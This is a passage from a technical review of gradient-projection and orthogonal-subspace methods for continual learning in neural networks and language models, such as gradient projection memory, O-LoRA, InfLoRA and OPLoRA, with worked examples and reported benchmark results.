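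Singular value decomposition then ranks the directions in each layer's activations. The square of the i-th singular value, σᵢ², is the part of the activations' total squared size that lies along the i-th direction. The method stores the smallest number of directions, k, that meets the energy threshold ε:

σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≥ ε × (the sum of all the σᵢ²).

Suppose a layer's squared singular values are 90, 8, 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 100. The first direction accounts for 90% of the total, the first two for 98% and the first three for 99.5%. A threshold of 97% therefore keeps two directions, and a threshold of 99% keeps three. With two directions kept, the unprotected 2% is a share of squared length, so a typical activation still has a component of about 14% of its length outside the protected subspace (the square root of 0.02 is about 0.14).

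When the next task begins, the method projects every gradient before taking a step. Write M for the table whose columns are the stored directions, each of length one. The projected gradient is

∇W − ∇W M Mᵀ.

Each row of ∇W holds the slopes for the weights that feed one output, one per input, so the row is a vector in the layer's input space. The formula removes each row's component in the protected subspace. If an old input x lies in that subspace, then MMᵀx = x, so the projected gradient times x is zero.

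After the second task, the method samples activations again and subtracts the part that the stored directions already cover. It then decomposes the remainder and adds new directions until the old and new ones together meet the threshold. Suppose the new activations have a total squared size of 100, of which 60 lies along stored directions, and the remainder has squared singular values of 30, 8 and 2. With a threshold of 97%, the first new direction raises the total to 90 and the second to 98, so the method adds two. Tasks with similar inputs can therefore share directions. The memory never shrinks, and as it grows, less room remains for new learning. A layer with 784 inputs can store at most 784 perpendicular directions.

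After ten tasks of shuffled digits, the memory held about 440,000 numbers. Orthogonal gradient descent, with 200 gradients per task, stored about 400 times as many. The method runs the decomposition once per task, so this step took only 0.2% of the total training time on shuffled digits and 3% on CIFAR-100.

### Orthogonal weight modification and Adam-NSCL

Orthogonal weight modification came first. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, multiply each layer's weight change by

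P = I − A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ,

where the columns of A are the old inputs, I is the identity matrix and α is a small positive constant. If α were zero and the inverse existed, P would remove everything inside the span of the old inputs. A positive α makes the removal gradual. Along a direction with squared singular value σ², P lets through a share α/(σ² + α) of the change, so it blocks directions that old inputs use heavily and lets through most of the change in those they barely use.

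Instead of storing A, the method updates P after each task with a recursive formula that uses the average input of one batch at a time. Averaging can remove a direction that is present in the individual inputs. For example, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) average to (1, 0), which gives no protection along (0, 1), although both inputs have a component in that direction.

Adam-NSCL, from Wang and colleagues, keeps a running average of xxᵀ over all the old input activations of each layer. The size of this matrix doesn't depend on the number of examples, and its singular values are the squared singular values of the activations, divided by the number of activations. The method's approximate null space consists of every direction whose singular value is at most *a* times the smallest one. Wang and colleagues tested this rule on ResNet-18, an image network, trained on the ImageNet photographs. With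 *a* = 50, the directions left free accounted for less than 5% of the activations' squared size in every layer. They also criticise orthogonal weight modification for relying on a matrix inverse that can be numerically unstable, though Zeng and colleagues' recursive formula avoids computing the inverse directly.

The table shows the share of a weight change that each of the three rules lets through along each of the four directions in the example above. The values of α and a are illustrative.

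| Squared singular value | 90 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient projection memory, 97% threshold | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient projection memory, 99% threshold | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Adam-NSCL, a = 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Orthogonal weight modification, α = 1 | 1% | 11% | 40% | 67% |

Zeng and colleagues trained a network on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet one after another. It reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 78.3% when it learned all the classes at once and 4.3% with ordinary sequential training. On 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, it reached 93.5%, compared with 97.5% and 35.9%. But only the final layer learned sequentially. A separate network, already trained on the same classes, turned each image into a fixed list of features, so the guarantee had to hold for just one layer whose inputs never changed. When that separate network had been trained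 on only 500 of the characters, accuracy on the other 3,255 was still close to 80%.

They also found a way around a limit shown by the two-weight example, that projection prevents the network from learning a new answer to an old input. They wanted one classifier to learn 40 attributes of the same faces in turn, such as whether a face is smiling or male. They put a fixed layer in front of the classifier that multiplies its activations by a different set of random numbers for each attribute. The same face then produces a different input for each attribute, so the classifier can learn a new answer despite the projection. It learned all 40 attributes with accuracy close to that of a network trained on them together, but it has to be told which attribute to judge.

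*Adaptive Orthogonal Projection for Continual Learning* (2022) later reported that the mathematical derivation of orthogonal weight modification has a problem and that a corrected method is significantly more accurate.

### Results on image tasks

Saha and colleagues compared gradient projection memory with earlier methods on ten tasks of shuffled digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Average accuracy and backward transfer were measured after five passes over each task's data, and the last column shows accuracy after one pass.

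| | Average accuracy | Backward transfer | Accuracy with one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 96.7% | – | 95.2% |
| Gradient projection memory | 93.9% | −0.03 | 91.7% |
| Orthogonal weight modification | 90.7% | −0.01 | 90.6% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 90.0% | −0.04 | 88.3% |
| Replay | 87.2% | −0.11 | 90.6% |
| A-GEM | 83.6% | −0.14 | 87.8% |
| GEM | 83.4% | −0.15 | 88.7% |
| Orthogonal gradient descent | 82.6% | −0.14 | 85.2% |

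The last column shows that replay, GEM, A-GEM and orthogonal gradient descent all ended with lower accuracy after five passes than after one, because the extra training caused more forgetting. For orthogonal gradient descent, this is consistent with stale gradients, since longer training moves the weights further from where the method measured its gradients. Stale gradients can't explain the decline for the other three, which compute new gradients at every step. They rely on a small set of stored images, and longer training probably fits those images without protecting the rest of the task. Gradient projection memory improved with more training, as expected, since its constraint doesn't weaken as the weights move.

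The comparison with replay was fair on storage, because the replay method kept 1,000 images, which take up slightly more space than the maximum that gradient projection memory could need on this network.

On CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks of ten classes, gradient projection memory reached 72.5% accuracy with a backward transfer of 0.00. Replay reached 71.7%, A-GEM 64.0% and joint training 79.6%. Since the network forgot essentially nothing, the seven-point gap to joint training must come from learning each task less well. Some of that gap comes from the constraint, and some from the advantage joint training has in learning all 100 classes together.

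Saha and colleagues also measured leakage directly, by multiplying the total weight change since the first task by the first task's activations. The product would be zero if the guarantee held exactly, but the measured values were spread around zero. When they raised the energy threshold, the spread narrowed, forgetting fell and accuracy rose.

Orthogonal weight modification reached only 50.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, with a backward transfer of −0.30. Saha and colleagues conclude that it doesn't scale well to convolutional networks. The method's use of batch averages may be part of the reason, though they did not test this.

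Adam-NSCL reached 75.0% on ten tasks from CIFAR-100 with a backward transfer of about −0.03, according to *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022), whose own refinement of the method added about two points. On 25 tasks from TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs, Adam-NSCL reached 59.1% and its backward transfer was about −0.07, so longer sequences still caused some forgetting. (The CIFAR-100 figures come from separate experiments and don't show which of the two methods is better.)

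### Where replay did better

In the CIFAR-100 test, the network is told which task an image belongs to and only has to choose among ten classes. Saha and colleagues also tried a harder test, in which the network learns one digit at a time and must then choose among all ten without being told the task. Gradient projection memory reached 70.7% accuracy with a backward transfer of −0.26. A method that trains a second network to generate old examples for replay reached 81.8% and −0.15. An older form of generative replay reached 59.6%, and elastic weight consolidation reached 10%, which is no better than guessing.

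The layer-by-layer guarantee doesn't help much here, because the network never trains on two digits together, so it never has to learn to distinguish them. A network trained only on zeros can reduce its loss to almost nothing by answering "zero" to every image. Projection then protects this response along all the directions that zeros share with other digits. Saha and colleagues believe that some replay, from stored or generated examples, is inevitable in this setting, and suggest combining it with gradient projection memory.

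Replay can also learn new tasks better. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Flattening Sharpness for Dynamic Gradient Projection Memory Benefits Continual Learning*, trained networks on ten tasks of shuffled digits and tested them on the fifth task immediately after they learned it. The network that used replay did best. Gradient projection memory kept the highest accuracy on old tasks but learned new ones less well, which Deng and colleagues attributed to the shrinking space left for new learning. Their own method relaxes the constraint on less important directions.

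### Why the final step must be projected

Saha and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent, so a gradient orthogonal to the old inputs gave a step orthogonal to them. Adam removes this guarantee, as it did in the small network with weights w₁ and w₂, because it divides a running average of each weight's gradient by an estimate of the gradient's typical size.

Suppose the old input is (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1), which is orthogonal to it. If gradients for the second weight have recently been half as large as those for the first, Adam doubles the second weight's step relative to the first's, giving (1, −2). The dot product of this step with (1, 1) is −1, so the old output changes. Removing the step's component along (1, 1) gives (1.5, −1.5), which leaves the old output unchanged. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also changes old outputs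 unless the projection covers it, because it shrinks the network's response to old inputs.

Adam-NSCL avoids the problem by letting Adam compute its step first and then projecting the result. This keeps the protection exact, but the projected step can point uphill on the new task, which a projected gradient step never does. Suppose the gradient is (2, 1), Adam rescales it to (1, 2), and the direction (1, 1) is protected. Projection turns Adam's step into (−0.5, 0.5), which has a dot product of −0.5 with the gradient, so taking this step would slightly increase the new task's loss. Wang and colleagues prove that the projected step never opposes Adam's own step, but that doesn't rule out this case.

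A better choice is the permitted step that reduces the new loss most, given how Adam weighs movement in each weight. In this example that step is (0.4, −0.4), which agrees with the gradient and leaves the old output unchanged. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* takes this approach.

In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the order matters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, for 60 Adam steps on eight examples and protected the strongest 99% of the directions in each weight matrix. The table shows how much of the weight change entered the protected directions and how much the loss on unrelated sentences rose.

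| | Change in protected directions | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 98% | 13.0 |
| Project the gradient | 69% | 0.72 |
| Project both gradient and final step | 0% | 3.28 |
| Project the final step | 0% | 0.13 |

Projecting only the gradient still prevented most of the damage, even though 69% of the change leaked. Projecting both the gradient and the final step removed the leakage but did more harm than projecting the gradient alone. One likely reason is that Adam enlarges small gradients. If projection removes most of the gradient first, Adam scales up what is left, and the weights move further in the unprotected directions. That movement can do damage because Chavan and colleagues protect directions of the weights, not of the activations that enter each layer, so the layer-by-layer guarantee doesn't apply.

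Some methods remove only part of the gradient in the protected directions, and Adam can undo this. In *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) halved the gradient along protected directions before passing it to Adam. Adam's estimate of typical gradient size also halved, and because Adam divides by that estimate, the effective learning rate in those directions rose by a factor of 2.14, close to the predicted 2.

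Their remedy is to compute the average from the projected gradient but estimate the gradient's size from the original one. On a sequence of eight text domains, this reduced their measure of forgetting from 11.0 to 9.1, compared with 12.6 for training without protection. When successive domains overlapped heavily, the same fix led to more forgetting than training without protection (14.1 against 13.2). Also reducing the strength of the projection as the overlap grew lowered forgetting to 9.4.

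In that harder test, replaying 0.5% of the old data gave 11.6, better than Adam-NSCL's 12.5. But Hu and colleagues class Adam-NSCL with the methods that project the gradient before passing it to Adam, whereas Wang and colleagues' algorithm projects after Adam. The original method may therefore do better than 12.5.

Researchers still use both orders. Hu and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning*, protect the layers that connect an image encoder to a language model by projecting their gradients, and justify this with an idealised step of plain gradient descent. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) also projects before AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and states that this rules out exact preservation. *Dually Constrained Parameter Projection for Continual Learning* (2026) instead projects the weight change,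 which is what the guarantee covers.

### Muon-OGD

Muon, a newer optimizer for language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. The running average of the gradient can be decomposed as G = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are output and input directions and Σ holds the singular values. Muon takes the step −ηUVᵀ, which sets all the nonzero singular values to 1, so the step is equally strong in every direction present in G. Among all steps that change the layer's response to any unit-length input by at most η, this one reduces the loss fastest, to first order.

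Muon preserves the constraint of gradient projection memory. If G maps an old input to zero, that input is orthogonal to every direction in V with a nonzero singular value, so UVᵀ also maps it to zero. Muon can break other constraints. Suppose the update must not change the weight from the first input to the first output, so its top-left entry must be zero. A gradient with rows (0, 1) and (1, 1) satisfies this, but Muon turns it into rows (−0.45, 0.89) and (0.89, 0.45). Setting the top-left entry back to zero would make the step larger than Muon allows.

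Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Muon-OGD*, build the constraint into the choice of step:

minimise ⟨G, Δ⟩, subject to ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ η and ⟨Cᵢ, Δ⟩ = 0 for every protected Cᵢ.

⟨G, Δ⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of G and Δ, and ‖Δ‖₂ is the largest factor by which Δ can stretch a vector. In the example, the solution is −η times the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The general problem has no closed-form solution. Muon-OGD adds an adjustable amount of each Cᵢ to G, applies Muon, checks how much of each Cᵢ remains in the result and corrects the amounts added. Lu and colleagues repeat this only once or twice per step, starting from the previous step's amounts, so the update satisfies the constraint only approximately.

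They also use a weaker constraint than gradient projection memory. They take the strongest input and output directions of the pretrained model and forbid updates that change how a protected input direction affects a protected output direction. An update can still change how a protected input direction affects unprotected output directions. With k directions on each side, this imposes k² conditions on a layer, whereas gradient projection memory imposes k conditions for every output. The weaker constraint leaves more room for learning, but the response to old inputs can change, so the layer-by-layer guarantee no longer holds.

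In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the compromise worked fairly well. On five text-classification tasks with T5-Large, an older language model, Muon-OGD averaged 78.9%, against 75.9% for the best earlier projection method they tested and 80.0% for joint training. Over 15 tasks, its lead over the earlier method was smaller, at 72.0% against 71.3%. On TRACE, a sequence of eight varied tasks for language models, it raised the final average of a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights from 48.4% to 49.4% and improved backward transfer from −7.1 to −4.7 points.

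They also trained a three-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on coding, then mathematics, then medicine. Its coding score was 32.9% after both the first and last stages, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning, it fell from 31.1% to 19.1%. These main comparisons don't include Muon without the constraint, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the projection and how much from the optimizer.

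## Keeping language-model updates in separate subspaces: orthogonal LoRA and its successors

In a large language model, storing gradients for every task quickly becomes impractical. The 200 gradients per task that orthogonal gradient descent usually keeps would take 400 GB for every billion weights. Storing each layer's main input directions takes far less space, but still requires running the model on earlier data to collect activations. The text a pretrained model learned from is often unavailable and far too varied for a few hundred samples to represent.

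Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes that don't require old data. Some use the small add-on matrices from earlier fine-tuning, and others use the pretrained weights.

### How LoRA and O-LoRA work

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter. The layer then computes

Wx + BAx.

The input factor A reduces the activation x to r numbers, and the output factor B turns those r numbers into a change in the layer's output. The rank r is small. With r = 8, the adapter for a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so at first the adapter doesn't change the layer's output.

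Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, proposed using old adapters in place of stored gradients. Fine-tuning changes a large model mostly within a low-dimensional subspace, so they hypothesised that an old task's adapter captures the subspace of that task's gradients. Their method, O-LoRA, freezes the adapters from earlier tasks, adds a new one to the query and value matrices of each attention layer, and trains it to minimise

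loss on the new task + λ Σᵢ ‖BᵢᵀBₜ‖²,

where t is the new task and the sum runs over all earlier tasks i. Each entry of BᵢᵀBₜ is the dot product of an old output direction and a new one, so the penalty is zero when the two adapters write to orthogonal subspaces.

Freezing the old adapters doesn't fully protect the old tasks. Inputs come without task labels, so the model adds every adapter to W, and inputs from old tasks also pass through the new adapters.

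The penalty is also weaker than a projection, because training can reduce it without making the subspaces more orthogonal. Halving B and doubling A leaves the update BA unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter of its value. The strength λ needs tuning too. It was 0.5 for most tasks but ranged from 0.02 to 5 in the longer task sequences.

(Papers disagree on the letters. Wang and colleagues write the adapter as AB, so their penalty on "A" applies to the output factor. In the more common notation, A is the input factor, so anyone who implements the penalty needs to check which side it constrains.)

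### What orthogonal outputs protect

Suppose the old adapter is B₁A₁, the new one is B₂A₂, and x is an old input. The new adapter changes the layer's response to x by B₂A₂x. If the output factors are orthogonal, then

B₁ᵀ(B₂A₂x) = (B₁ᵀB₂)A₂x = 0.

The change is therefore orthogonal to every output of the old adapter, but it can be nonzero. It is guaranteed to be zero only if A₂x = 0, which is a condition on the input factor A₂.

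For example, suppose a layer passes two numbers through unchanged, and an old adapter doubles the first. The old input (1, 0) then gives (2, 0). The table shows what each of two new adapters does to that response.

| New adapter | Output direction B₂ | Input direction A₂ | Response to the old input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | (2, 0) |
| Orthogonal to the old adapter's output | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
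| Orthogonal to the old input | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |

The adapter that satisfies O-LoRA's constraint changes the response to the old input, but the adapter orthogonal to that input does not, even though its output has the same direction as the old adapter's.

An output-side constraint can still protect the old loss to some extent. The loss gradient for an old example is δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal at the layer's output, so to first order the new adapter changes the old loss by

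δᵀB₂A₂x = (δᵀB₂)(A₂x).

This is zero if either factor is zero. If B₂ is orthogonal to the old error signals, small updates leave the old loss unchanged. Orthogonal gradient descent gives the same kind of local protection. The input-side constraint, by contrast, works for updates of any size.

### Whether an old adapter can stand in for old gradients

O-LoRA's output-side protection works only if B₁ spans the old error signals. Some overlap is plausible because, under plain gradient descent, B₁ starts at zero and each step adds combinations of error signals to its columns, so the columns lie in the span of the error signals seen during training. But an adapter of rank 8 can hold at most eight independent combinations. These combinations also come from all of training, while the protection depends on the gradients at the final weights.

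A more basic problem is that an adapter contains only the changes made for the old task, which may also depend on abilities the pretrained model already had. For example, if the pretrained model already recognises negation, a sentiment classifier can use that ability without its adapter changing the relevant directions. A later adapter could then damage that ability while still satisfying the orthogonality constraint.

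Moving the penalty to the input factors wouldn't fix this. A₁ starts out random, and training adds combinations of old inputs to it, so each of its rows mixes old inputs with random numbers. Making A₂'s rows orthogonal to those rows doesn't make A₂x zero.

Wang and colleagues tested their hypothesis indirectly. With the penalty (λ = 0.5), training on a new task raised the loss on old examples less than without it (λ = 0). It also changed the hidden activations of T5-base, a small language model, less in every layer. These results show that the penalty reduces interference, but not that it works because adapters capture old gradients. A direct test would compute the old task's gradients and measure how much of their squared length lies in the adapter's subspace.

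Their experiment on rank is also ambiguous. Raising the rank from 2 to 16 improved T5-base's average accuracy only from 73.0% to 74.2%. They conclude that the gradient subspace has few dimensions, but we would expect a similar result if covering the old gradients contributed little to the benefit. In *Budget-Adaptive Adapter Tuning in Orthogonal Subspaces for Continual Learning in LLMs*, Wan, Du and colleagues (2025) later used training to determine the rank for each task and layer, again with an output-side constraint. Their adapters used 58.5% fewer parameters on the short benchmark described below and were slightly more accurate.

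### Results with O-LoRA

The main experiments used T5-large on a short sequence of text-classification tasks and on a sequence of 15 tasks. The table shows average accuracy after the last task, averaged over three task orders.

| | Short benchmark | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | 28.5% | 7.4% |
| One adapter, trained on each task in turn | 43.7% | 1.6% |
| Replay | 57.8% | 54.2% |
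| A new adapter per task, no penalty | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| O-LoRA | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| A separate model per task | 70.0% | 78.1% |
| Joint training | 80.0% | 76.5% |

Much of O-LoRA's improvement comes from freezing old adapters. On 15 tasks, giving each task its own adapter raises accuracy from 1.6% to 61.2%, and the orthogonality penalty adds another 8.4 points. O-LoRA still falls 8.5 points short of separate models on these tasks, and its accuracy ranges from 64.8% to 72.3% depending on task order. On the short benchmark, the penalty adds 9.4 points and O-LoRA beats separate models, which Wang and colleagues attribute to knowledge carried over from earlier tasks.

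They also measured LLaMA-7B's general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%. The model scored 37.5% after instruction tuning. They then trained it on one of the short task sequences, and its score fell to 33.6% with O-LoRA, 28.6% with a new adapter per task and no penalty, and 23.3% with a single adapter. So the model lost about 30% of its margin over guessing with O-LoRA, and about 70% with a new adapter per task and no penalty.

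It isn't obvious why the penalty should help here, since most of that knowledge is in the pretrained weights, which no old adapter represents. The penalty may help simply by making the updates smaller. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (Cao and Wu, 2025) offers some support for this in its comparison of O-LoRA with N-LoRA. N-LoRA penalises the absolute size of the new update's entries, which makes most of them close to zero, and does not use the directions of old adapters. It reached 78.8% on the short benchmark, three points above O-LoRA.

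### Two changes to the mechanism: OLieRA and GORP

Cao and Wu's own method, OLieRA, multiplies the pretrained weights instead of adding to them. Each weight is multiplied by the exponential of the matching entry in BA, so for small updates the new weights are approximately

W + W ⊙ BA,

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The idea is to preserve the structure of the weights, because large weights change more than small ones and no weight changes sign. It also means that B no longer determines which output directions the update can reach. With rank 1, for instance, the update rescales the rows and columns of W, so what it writes depends on W as well. Cao and Wu therefore apply their orthogonality penalty to the whole update:

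‖exp(ΔWᵢ) exp(ΔWⱼ)ᵀ‖.

This penalty can't make the two matrices orthogonal. Exponentials are always positive, so every entry of the matrices' product is a sum of positive numbers and so never zero. For small updates, each entry is close to the number of inputs to the layer, regardless of the updates' directions. OLieRA reached 79.6% on the short benchmark, close to the 80.0% for joint training, and beat the best earlier result on 15 tasks by 0.2 points. Those gains probably didn't come from orthogonality between tasks.

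In *Continual Gradient Low-Rank Projection Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) return to using actual gradients. They argue that adapter factors are too static to stand in for a gradient space that keeps changing. Their method, GORP, uses the running average of each layer's gradient that the Adam optimizer already keeps. At the end of a task, GORP finds the main directions of this average by singular value decomposition and adds enough of them to the protected subspace to meet an energy threshold. On later tasks, it projects the gradients of both the adapters and some full weight matrices.

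This gives GORP a record of real gradients with almost no overhead. But with Adam's usual settings, the running average mostly reflects the last ten or so batches. By then the loss gradients of many examples have nearly vanished, which is why Farajtabar and colleagues stored output gradients instead. Averaging over batches can also cancel directions that individual examples use, as it does in orthogonal weight modification.

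### InfLoRA: an exact constraint on the input side

Liang and Li (2024), in *InfLoRA*, impose the condition A₂x = 0 directly. They worked with vision transformers, image networks with the same kind of attention layers as language models. Before each new task, InfLoRA does the following in every layer that gets an adapter:

1. Pass the new task's examples through the network and record the layer's inputs.
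2. Subtract the part of those inputs that lies along stored directions from old tasks. A refinement of gradient projection memory supplies the directions.
3. Find the r strongest directions in what remains and use them as the rows of the input factor A.
4. Freeze A and train only the output factor B.

Training B alone is equivalent to fine-tuning W within the subspace spanned by the rows of A. The gradient for B is δ(Ax)ᵀ = δxᵀAᵀ, so a step of plain gradient descent changes BA by −ηδxᵀAᵀA, which is the ordinary step for W projected onto the rows of A.

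This design also avoids the problem Adam causes for other projection methods. If Ax = 0 for an old input, then BAx = 0 for any B, so the optimizer can rescale B's gradient without changing the response to that input. Some interference remains because the stored directions cover most but not all of the old activations.

Liang and Li tested how much each part of the design contributes, using ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of 200 classes of object. They split the classes into 5 or 20 tasks and measured final accuracy across all tasks.

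| Choice of input factor | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.5% | 56.2% |
| Main directions of the new task | 67.0% | 40.7% |
| Random, but orthogonal to old inputs | 75.9% | 68.8% |
| Main directions of the new task, orthogonal to old inputs | 77.5% | 71.0% |

Orthogonality to old inputs makes by far the most difference. On 20 tasks, making a random input factor orthogonal to them raises the score by 12.6 points. Choosing the new task's main directions without that constraint lowers the score by 15.5 points, presumably because the strongest directions in one set of images are also strong in the others. Once the constraint removes this overlap, the same choice adds 2.2 points.

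Joint training reached 81.1%, so on 20 tasks InfLoRA still fell 10 points short. It also needs activations from every old task, including the pretraining if that is what one wants to protect. (In these experiments the list of stored directions was empty before the first task, so InfLoRA protected what the network learned in the sequence and not what it had learned before.)

### OPLoRA: protecting the strongest directions of the weights

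If no old data are available, the pretrained weights may themselves indicate what to protect. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into a list of triples, each with an input direction vᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a singular value σᵢ, such that

Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ.

The layer amplifies directions with large singular values and nearly ignores those with small ones. Xiong and Xie (2025), in *OPLoRA*, assume that the essential knowledge lies in the k triples with the largest singular values. They put the adapter between two fixed projections:

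ΔW = (I − UₖUₖᵀ) BA (I − VₖVₖᵀ),

where the columns of Uₖ and Vₖ are the protected output and input directions.

They prove that one projection isn't enough to preserve the triples. Suppose W has rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), and the method protects the strongest triple, which turns the input (1, 0) into (10, 0). An output-side projection sets the top row of the update to zero but still allows an update with rows (0, 0) and (3, 1). The input (1, 0) would then produce (10, 3). Adding the input-side projection sets the first column of the update to zero too, which keeps the response at (10, 0).

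The input-side projection keeps the layer's response to every protected input direction the same. The output-side projection prevents the update from changing the output along the protected output directions, whatever the input. Both projections are part of the layer, so they apply whatever the values of A and B, and Adam can't undo them. Using a fast approximate decomposition causes slight leakage. With k = 128, about 0.3% of the update's squared size lay in the protected output directions of the one matrix they examined. Training on one dataset took 6 hours 12 minutes, compared with 5 hours 13 minutes for ordinary LoRA.

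The constraint is quite mild, since protecting 128 directions on each side of a square layer with 4,096 inputs leaves 94% of the weight matrix's dimensions free. The benefits are often small too. Xiong and Xie fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on commonsense questions and tested it on three unrelated skills. OPLoRA with k = 128 scored 29.9% on mathematics (against 29.1% for ordinary LoRA), 20.4% on coding (against 20.2%) and 43.6% on reading comprehension (against 43.1%). With k = 16, all three reported scores match LoRA's exactly.

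The differences were larger after training on mathematics. The table includes two other LoRA variants that initialize the adapter differently from ordinary LoRA. PiSSA starts it in the strongest singular directions and MiLoRA in the weakest, and neither constrains it after that.

| | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Easy science questions | Hard science questions | Social reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 44.9% | 62.2% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
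| PiSSA | 48.1% | 60.0% | 36.4% | 43.9% |
| MiLoRA | 45.3% | 67.1% | 41.2% | 44.9% |
| OPLoRA, k = 128 | 49.4% | 67.3% | 42.2% | 45.5% |

OPLoRA does best on all four tests. But MiLoRA, which uses no projection, does almost as well on the easy science questions, where OPLoRA's lead over LoRA is largest. Xiong and Xie don't give the model's scores before fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much forgetting there was to prevent.

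### Constrained full fine-tuning

In *Sculpting Subspaces*, Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to all of a model's weights. Before each task, their method decomposes every weight matrix. It then freezes the components with large singular values and trains the rest. Because it repeats the decomposition for each task, it doesn't need to store directions from earlier ones.

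The method freezes more directions in layers whose outputs point much the same way as their inputs, on the assumption that these layers matter more for passing information along. With the default settings, it freezes about 80% of directions on average. Computing the layers' importance scores requires a small buffer of examples from the previous task. An alternative schedule needs no old data and freezes the strongest (i − 1)/n of the directions for task i out of n.

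They describe the constraint in two ways that aren't equivalent. Their projection formula removes only the part of the gradient that connects frozen input directions to frozen output directions, the same weak constraint that Muon-OGD uses. Their training procedure instead keeps the trainable components orthogonal to the frozen ones on both sides, as OPLoRA does. If 80% of the directions in a square layer are frozen, the formula leaves 36% of the weight matrix's dimensions free and the two-sided version leaves 4%. They also project the gradients before the optimizer AdamW rescales them, so, contrary to their claim, the updates aren't strictly orthogonal to the frozen directions.

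On T5-large, the method beat O-LoRA by 0.1 points on the short benchmark and by 1.7 points on 15 tasks. The short benchmark has five datasets, but each listed task order uses only four. The gap was larger on the eight TRACE tasks with Llama 2 7B Chat.

| | Average accuracy | Backward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | 23.0% | −8.3 |
| O-LoRA | 41.3% | −6.2 |
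| Constrained full fine-tuning | 48.4% | −7.1 |
| Joint training | 52.3% | – |

Constrained fine-tuning forgets slightly more than O-LoRA, so its advantage comes from learning the tasks better. The averages imply that accuracy on each task just after training was about 54.6% for constrained fine-tuning and 46.7% for O-LoRA. Constrained fine-tuning loses 7.1 points to forgetting, only a little less than the 8.3 points for ordinary fine-tuning, although Nayak and colleagues describe the remaining forgetting as nearly negligible.

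After the eight tasks, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had risen from 46.6% to 47.7%, but its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, had fallen from 26.1% to 7.7%. They attribute the drop to a lack of worked reasoning in the training data, a problem other methods share. The freezing schedule may also have contributed. They report that an average of 56% of the directions were trainable in their TRACE experiments, which matches what the schedule that uses no old data would give for eight tasks. That schedule freezes nothing during the first task, so it would have left the pretrained model unprotected then.

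In their ablations with Llama 2 7B on the short benchmark, accuracy depended heavily on both the frozen share and the projection. The default settings reached 79.6%. Halving both settings that control the frozen share lowered accuracy to 51.5%, and freezing nearly everything lowered it to 48.0%. Accuracy fell to 31.2% when they kept the default share but let the trainable components drift into the frozen directions, which the projection normally prevents, so freezing the strong components is not enough on its own.

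### Whether large singular values mark what matters

A large singular value means that a layer amplifies a direction, but it doesn't show how often old inputs use that direction. The harm from an update ΔW depends on those inputs, because the layer's response to an old input x changes by ΔWx, which doesn't include W or its singular values.

Suppose W has rows (10, 0) and (0, 0.1), and a typical old input is (0.1, 5). The layer shrinks the large second number, so its output is (1, 0.5). OPLoRA with k = 1 would protect only the first direction, so an update that adds 1 to the bottom-right weight would satisfy both projections and change the output to (1, 5.5).

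Nayak and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their method assumes that old inputs lie mostly along the strong directions, and they note that new training could reactivate directions the model had learned to suppress. They base the assumption on the curvature of the loss. Near the end of training on an old task, the loss rises fastest along the directions where it curves most, and earlier experiments found that these tend to overlap with the strongest singular directions of the weights.

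However, in a single linear layer with squared error, the curvature term for an old input is ½‖ΔWx‖², which again depends only on the inputs. Any overlap with the singular directions of W must come from training. Some overlap is likely because gradient descent builds weights from products of errors and inputs, so directions that are strong in the inputs tend to become strong in the weights. But training can also make a layer insensitive to a common input direction, as in the example.

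They checked the assumption on one weight matrix of Granite 8B, a model with 40 layers. Using inputs from an earlier task, they measured the average size of the component along each singular direction. The first three averaged 55.5, 18.1 and 1.8, and the rest were smaller still. The drop is steep, but the tail contains about 4,000 directions. If their components averaged 0.5, their combined length would be about 32, more than the 18.1 along the second direction. The other matrices may also behave differently.

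In another experiment, they deleted the weakest singular components from individual matrices of the same model. Some deletions did no harm or even improved its scores, but for one type of attention matrix, removing 10% of the components lowered the average benchmark score in 9 of 12 cases. Retraining can also change the model more than deletion does. Removing a component with a singular value of 0.1 changes the matrix's output by at most a tenth of the input's length, whereas new training can give that direction a much larger weight.

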